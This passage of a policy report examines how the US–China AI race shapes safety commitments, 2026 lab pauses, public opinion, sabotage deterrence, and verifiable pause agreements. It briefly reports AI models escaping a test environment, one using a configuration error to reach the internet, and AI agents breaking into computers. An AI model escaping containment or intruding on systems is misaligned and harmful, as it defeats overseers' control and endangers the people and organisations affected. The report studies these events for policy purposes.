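The Accord has no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and notes that the controls don't seem to apply to the rest of the industry. Gan points out that the companies don't have to publish what the auditors find.

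On 3 December the White House said that the companies in the Accord had agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026. They are to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports.

Trump's belief in the race didn't stop him from supporting safety checks, but it probably influenced their form. He could accept what he called "self-policing" without appearing to slow America down. His general dislike of regulation may also have played a part, as may many companies' preference for voluntary commitments over laws. The Accord treats its signatories alike, so no American developer that signed it can gain much by complaining that the others are exempt.

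### Promises with exceptions for competitors

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. The company said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

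In February 2026, Anthropic relaxed a promise from its original 2023 policy to pause development if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* describes the change as a shift from a hard stop to roadmaps and reports.

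Both companies have good evidence that a promise to stop unilaterally might achieve little. According to an article in Lawfare, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with technological catastrophes, asked all laboratories in 2023 to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused.

These exceptions show that competition affects safety promises, but they reveal little about rivalry between countries. The competitor could be DeepSeek or an American company, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have wanted the same exceptions if every frontier developer were American.

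The roadmaps have also produced some safety work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards in October 2026, almost three months early. However, Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself. Such targets also can't replace a promise to stop, since a company can meet all of them while building something it doesn't know how to control.

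### The pauses of 2026

Both companies paused some of their work several times after making such pauses optional. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported the decision. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its strengthened environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October.

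Anthropic also slowed some of its work that summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step. But he wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, and said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a longer delay, moving the initial training of its next model from November to January. It said it would extend the delay if its safety and security work had not progressed enough by then. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company said no incident had prompted the decision, which sets it apart from OpenAI's pauses.

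Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American companies. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei put China six to twelve months behind. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest American competitor, a six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead, but only about 12 to 23 per cent of a six- to twelve-month lead over China. Most measurements from 2026 put China closer than that, but six weeks would not erase even a four-month lead. In the short run, then, a company that pauses mostly risks losing customers to other American companies.

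Investors didn't seem to mind the pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that shares in Anthropic, which had joined the stock market on 19 November, rose about 7 per cent when trading opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as rumours had been spreading all weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Still, the rise suggests that markets don't always punish caution. Customers who have read about AI agents breaking into other companies' computers may prefer a supplier that takes its time.

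The pauses show that belief in a race with China doesn't prevent short unilateral delays, but they don't show what would happen if a company needed a year. In September Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. Six weeks is about a ninth of a year. He has also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, and Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait.

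### What the people asking for a slowdown say about China

By the end of August 2026, many Anthropic employees and some of its leaders had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories wanted governments to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They asked for the means to slow down later, which is a smaller request than asking for a pause.

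Amodei (2026) published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. He wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly, and that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom". He asked for outside evaluators in every frontier company, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself.

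In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives three reasons not to stop AI development altogether: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. In his account, competition between companies explains why they take too little care, and rivalry with China helps explain why they can't stop. If he is right, a law that limited the speed of every American company would deal with the first problem, but how strict it could be would depend on the chance of China overtaking them.

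The New Indian Express notes that his plan, awkwardly, asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead over China at the same time. The two aims are compatible if chip controls slow China more than the rules slow America, but such a plan gives Chinese leaders little reason to cooperate. Global Times called the September essay a "Cold War playbook", according to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026). In Washington, Trump complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that made only China happy, AFP reported on TechCentral.ie. People in each capital could thus portray the same call for caution as helping the other country.

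OpenAI had argued in June that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", should set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This is reasonable, since a common rule would remove much of the commercial disadvantage of being cautious. It is also convenient for a company that doesn't want to be the first to take precautions, as long as the government shows no sign of acting.

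### Money and staff

Nobody outside the companies can say how much they spend on safety. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicising the risks, but he gives no number. In November the company said it was moving more than 100 employees from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in the months before. This is a large shift of skilled people, but outsiders can't work out what share of the staff works on safety without totals for the old and new teams.

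Outsiders have tried counting people and papers instead. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people worldwide work full-time on AI safety, about 600 of them in technical research. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that about 2 per cent of AI research papers from 2017 to 2022 dealt with safety, though the number of safety papers more than quadrupled in that time.

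These figures don't include computing power, which can cost more than salaries, or unpublished work inside companies. People also disagree about what to count, because some safety work also has commercial value. For example, teaching a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests is safety work, but it also makes banks and schools more willing to buy the product.

The figures are even less useful for judging the effect of the race. Showing that fear of China reduced safety work would require several years of comparable spending data and a way to estimate what companies would have spent without that fear. Even OpenAI's broken promise of computing power for its superalignment team is poor evidence, because the company disbanded the team before DeepSeek's R1 made China an obvious competitor. Commercial pressure from Google and Anthropic is a more likely cause.

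### When fear of losing pays for safety

Fear of a rival can also produce safety work. The 2025 American action plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, yet it calls for research on understanding, controlling and strengthening AI systems, partly because the armed forces can't rely on machines that behave unpredictably. In June 2026 Trump, who had opposed most AI regulation, ordered federal agencies to develop classified tests for identifying the most capable models. Developers could then choose to give the government up to 30 days of access before a wider release, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) suggests that the cybersecurity risks of frontier models prompted the order.

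Fear of theft has a similar effect on companies. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. In May it argued that America's main task was to avoid squandering its advantage over China, which would be difficult if Chinese spies could copy American models. Anthropic would also want to protect its models from criminals and American competitors, so fear of China does not fully explain its security work.

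Security and alignment are different problems, but they overlap more than they used to. OpenAI's research model got onto the internet through a configuration error, and a foreign hacker might use the same kind of weakness to get in. Fixing such errors helps contain models as well as keep out hackers. But a government that cared only about China might fund security and neglect alignment.

### Whether voters accept the argument

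If race framing weakens safety rules through public opinion, mentioning China should make people less willing to accept them. The best-known survey experiment on the subject, published in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), instead tested the effect of adding an argument about the race. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe had the polling company YouGov survey 2,000 American adults in June 2018. Everyone read that the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. Some people, chosen at random, also read an argument that America had to stay ahead, that a race could lead to catastrophic accidents, or that all humans share an interest in avoiding one.

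The argument for staying ahead had no clear effect on people's views. According to Zhang and Dafoe, the warning about accidents led to a 27 per cent drop in agreement that America should invest more in military AI, but did not clearly raise support for cooperation with China. Many people saw no conflict between the two policies, and 29 per cent agreed with both. Even the control group read about China, so the experiment can't show how mentioning the country affects people's views. The questions were also about weapons and cooperation rather than safety rules, and the experiment is now eight years old.

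Ordinary polls suggest that most Americans want AI rules even when asked to weigh them against speed. In a 2025 Gallup survey of more than 3,000 adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants America to out-compete China, 80 per cent preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while only 9 per cent preferred developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules.

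The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, asked about a thousand Americans in 2024 to choose between a careful, controlled approach and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. The wording helped, because the institute described that approach as a way to keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. The two polls differ in too many ways to show how mentioning foreign rivals affects people's answers. To measure that, a pollster would have to split one sample randomly in half and ask both halves the same question about a safety law, adding a sentence about China for only one half.

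## What states can do instead of racing

Most Americans in those polls would accept slower AI development, but China might not slow down. The US government could prepare to survive a Chinese breakthrough, threaten to sabotage one, or negotiate limits that both countries can check. How well each option would work depends on how much the first country to reach advanced AI would gain.

### Making second place survivable

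Frelinger and Mueller call their strategy "AGI Rideout". They want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and on keeping as many options as possible for afterwards, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. In practice, this means making the AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter military AI that a rival might suddenly acquire.

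They draw on the changes that steadied the Cold War's nuclear rivalry. In the early 1950s, for example, RAND analysts led by Albert Wohlstetter found that a surprise Soviet attack could destroy many American bombers at their overseas bases. The Air Force decided to keep most of its bombers at home and use the foreign bases mainly for refuelling. This made a surprise attack less attractive, though it did nothing to stop the Soviet Union from building better weapons.

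*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), from RAND, describes an exercise in which participants responded to an imaginary AI crisis. They thought a successful response would depend on preparation, and their priorities were the ability to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks quickly, tougher critical infrastructure, and a detailed plan. All three would help against a foreign government, a criminal gang or an AI that had escaped its owners, so a country can start on them without knowing which it will face.

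Resilience works best if the prize is modest or preparation can make it so. A country that expects to survive coming second has less to lose by being careful, which makes restraint easier in most race models. Jackson adds that even a small advantage in resilience could compound into a decisive one.

But if AGI could disarm a nuclear power within weeks, spare transformers and backup data centres would not protect a country. Resilience is also slow to build, since a utility may wait years for a large transformer. Rivals may not see resilience as purely defensive, because a country that can withstand retaliation can attack more safely. Resilience also does little to stop a hurried developer from losing control of its AI.

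### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) assume a much larger prize. They expect rivals to sabotage a country that tries to dominate the world through AI before it succeeds, and they think this threat could keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war.

AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a country that builds superintelligence will either control it and be able to threaten its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case, and a government that expects them to succeed has less reason to start. The possible attacks range from spying and cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres.

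Longterm Wiki, a reference site, summarises objections to the plan from critics at several research organisations. The first is that a country may not detect a dangerous project in time. From outside, a data centre designing the next model looks just like one answering customers' questions, and the most important advance might be a new training method that leaves no physical trace.

Countries would also have to agree on what justifies an attack. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but nobody knows which improvement would make an AI model too dangerous to tolerate. Suppose one in ten large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and intelligence agencies identify 90 per cent of the real bids but also raise false alarms about 20 per cent of the harmless projects. Only a third of their alarms would be correct, so a government that acted on every alarm would mostly attack harmless projects.

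The third objection is escalation. A mild attack may achieve little. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. A missile strike would do more damage, but China and the United States, unlike Iran, have nuclear weapons they could use to retaliate.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends deterrence through threats of sabotage against its critics. It argues that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an advantage that nobody could overcome, and that if threats of sabotage are coming anyway, governments might as well make them predictable. But the Soviet Union did not attack the Manhattan Project, and the United States did not attack the Soviet or Chinese bomb programmes. Leaders have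 been more passive than this argument assumes, perhaps because they doubted that the prize was so decisive or that an attack would work.

Michael Mazarr of RAND calls MAIM compelling in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, but he wants great powers to rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of enforcing limits on AI by threatening to attack each other. This approach avoids the danger of preventive war, but each country would still need a way to know that the other was restraining itself.

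### Why a halted leader stays ahead for so long

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how much time a country would have to respond if its rival secretly broke an agreement to pause. Suppose the leader stops and a follower six months behind carries on. One might expect the follower to draw level in six months, but Gan's answer is 12, because the follower had been keeping up largely by copying. A simplified version of his model with round numbers shows why:

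1. The leader is 30 units ahead. The follower's own research covers 1 unit a month.
2. Copying closes about 13 per cent of the gap each month, which is 4 units when the gap is 30.
3. While the leader keeps moving, the follower advances 5 units a month, so it is 30 ÷ 5 = 6 months behind.
4. When the leader stops, the gap shrinks and there is less left to copy. After six months about 9 units remain, and copying now adds little more than 1 unit a month.
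5. The follower draws level after about 12 months.

In the full model, research speeds up as AI improves, and copying supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress.

Gan's 12-month catch-up time is an assumption, however. He took it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, then calculated how much copying would make the two figures consistent. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months. If Graylin is right that China owes most of its progress to its own researchers, a pause by the leader would therefore be riskier than Gan's example implies.

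A leader acting alone could stop for at most 12 months in this example before its rival overtook it. It could stay ahead for longer by slowing down instead of stopping. In Gan's model, the leader could do this by putting about 0.9 per cent of its computing power into capability research, because the follower has so much less computing power. The leader would still have less and less time to respond as the gap narrowed.

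### Why an agreement runs out of time

If both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same, but Gan assumes that they keep installing chips, doubling their computing power every six months. Extra chips bring diminishing returns, so research capacity doubles only once a year. A country that starts cheating in the second year has the same models as on the first day of the pause but much more capacity to improve them, so it needs less time to catch up.

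Gan then works out whether checking for cheats would be worthwhile. In his example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1, and a successful secret advance is worth 3.2. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts its programme and the cheat gets only 1. Once the chance of discovery exceeds about 32 per cent, cheating is worth less on average than restraint.

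As the catch-up time falls, inspectors have to search harder to reach that 32 per cent. Restraint is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than 1.5.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | The same at half the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 0.50 |
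| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.90 |

The cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9, after which the countries would rather race than pay. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds until month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause would remain for a cheat to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never sign. If restarting in response to a cheat takes two months, cooperation ends at month 10.9 instead of 18.9.

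### What the dates depend on

All these values are assumptions, and Gan says the dates are not estimates of how long a real treaty would last. The size of the prize matters most. In the example, each government values strategic control at 4 and everything else about survival at 1. If each valued control at 2, complying and secretly advancing would both be worth 1.6, so governments would gain nothing by cheating and the agreement would need no monitoring.

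Gan also treats a country as having lost if its rival overtakes it during the pause. But in his simulation, even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader did nothing for 36 months, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Being overtaken is a disaster only if the follower can do something decisive with a temporary lead.

Other assumptions make the agreement look easier than it would be. A 32 per cent chance of discovery may make cheating not worth the risk, but more than two-thirds of attempts would still go undetected. A government that insisted on a 90 per cent chance of catching a cheat would have to pay about 5.2 for monitoring on the first day, far more than the 1.5 it gains from restraint. Such a government would sign only if monitoring cost less than 30 per cent of what Gan assumes.

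Agreements are also harder to reach when countries have equal computing power. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and the countries would never reach an agreement at the original price, though they could at half that price. So if China made enough of its own chips, it might be harder to reach an agreement with, even if its models were no better.

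Greater danger doesn't necessarily make the agreement easier to maintain either. The payoffs above assume a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, but Gan's simulation of a race gives 80 per cent. At that level of risk, the leader would rather let a cheat get ahead than restart the race, and the cheat knows it. The threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, so the agreement works from month 6.1 to 10.4.

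The effect of a pause depends on what happens afterwards. In the simulation, a 24-month mutual pause with safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe to 7 per cent if the first country to finish can make everyone safe, perhaps by using its AI for defence. If the second country carries on developing its own AI, the chance of catastrophe is 79 per cent.

### Plan A and the inspectors

The AI Futures Project has proposed a longer pause, which it calls Plan A. As Gan describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause development in 2035, when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, let inspectors count its chips and audit its data centres, train models only in audited facilities, and open its research to the other.

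Five years is much longer than 18.9 or 31.8 months. The comparison isn't exact, because Gan's pause begins earlier, with AI that can do a machine-learning engineer's work. Stopping later would probably let a cheating country advance faster, since better models do better research. But Plan A's inspectors would already be counting chips. If the treaty also stopped both countries from adding computing power, catch-up time in Gan's model would no longer shrink. That limit would have a serious drawback, because hospitals, banks and software companies use the same chips.

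*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives another reason to stop early. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run it. Inspectors can find a huge training run much more easily than a cabinet of chips in a basement. Once a model that can automate AI research exists, inspectors would have to find the cabinets too, and no country could easily prove that it had deleted every copy of it. Plan A would pause at about the point where this becomes a serious problem.

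Barnett thinks new chips are fairly easy to track, because only a few factories make the best ones. Smuggled chips and those in secret military data centres are harder to track. If nobody trusted the monitoring equipment, countries could switch their chips off and let their rivals' inspectors confirm it, but then they couldn't use the AI they already had.

Better training methods could gradually make any limit on the size of training runs ineffective. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. Even at the slowest of these rates, a training run that now needs 10,000 chips would need about 41 after five years. A long pause would therefore probably have to restrict research as well as chips.

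Research is harder to inspect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every computer cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers working in secret would eventually need more chips, which would make them easier to find.

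Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance and says that some are not yet ready to use. Several have good precedents:

- America's financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.
- Resident inspectors have worked at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.
- The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, though none has ever done so.

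Others are more speculative, such as better lie detectors or AI that reads a company's code and reports only violations. Companies would have to trust that AI with their secrets, and inspectors would have to trust that nobody had tampered with it.

Scher and Barnett work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have drafted an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, but they are frank about the difficulties. Scher thinks a ban could cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, mainly because most people obey the law, though he calls this figure speculative. Even 1 per cent might be too much if it all took place in one secret government laboratory.

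### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials are discussing far more modest steps. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026). Trump and Xi then agreed to set up the incident channel and continue the talks. The White House said the new dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

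The channel would let one government warn the other about a dangerous AI incident before the other mistook it for a deliberate attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country was a likely reason to use it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo said both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on.

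This kind of cooperation doesn't require either country to give up its lead, so it could work even if both think the prize is enormous, but it would do little to stop them racing. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

Bessent expected the two sides to use the November round to share testing methods and ways of keeping people in command of AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Neither government appears to have published an account of a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the planned round took place.

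The main result of the Shenzhen talks was a spoken understanding about military AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders wanted people to be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer report from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI "under human control".

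Trump and Xi's understanding may be useful, but its scope is unclear. A rule about every military decision would cover a drone choosing a single target, while a rule about major actions might not. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by late November neither side had explained how the pledge would work. The pledge builds on one from November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

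Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump told reporters he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but also repeated his September line that whoever wins AI wins everything. Bessent said that America "must stay ahead". The Commerce Department issued its new rules on rented chips only three days before the leaders met. Their next chance to add details to the guardrails is the G20 summit in Miami in December.

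Chinese commentators have noticed that calls for caution come with tighter controls. In a Global Times article that the Russian state outlet Sputnik republished as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said of American AI companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic show that he was wrong that no company would slow down. But Amodei's slowdown proposal did include stricter chip controls, so the suspicion has some basis.

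Americans have the opposite fear. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was that China might not slow down as well. The United States could reduce this danger by widening its lead before stopping. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader raises the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, which gives inspectors longer to find a cheat. But Beijing would see a crackdown on copying as further evidence that the Americans want only China to slow down.
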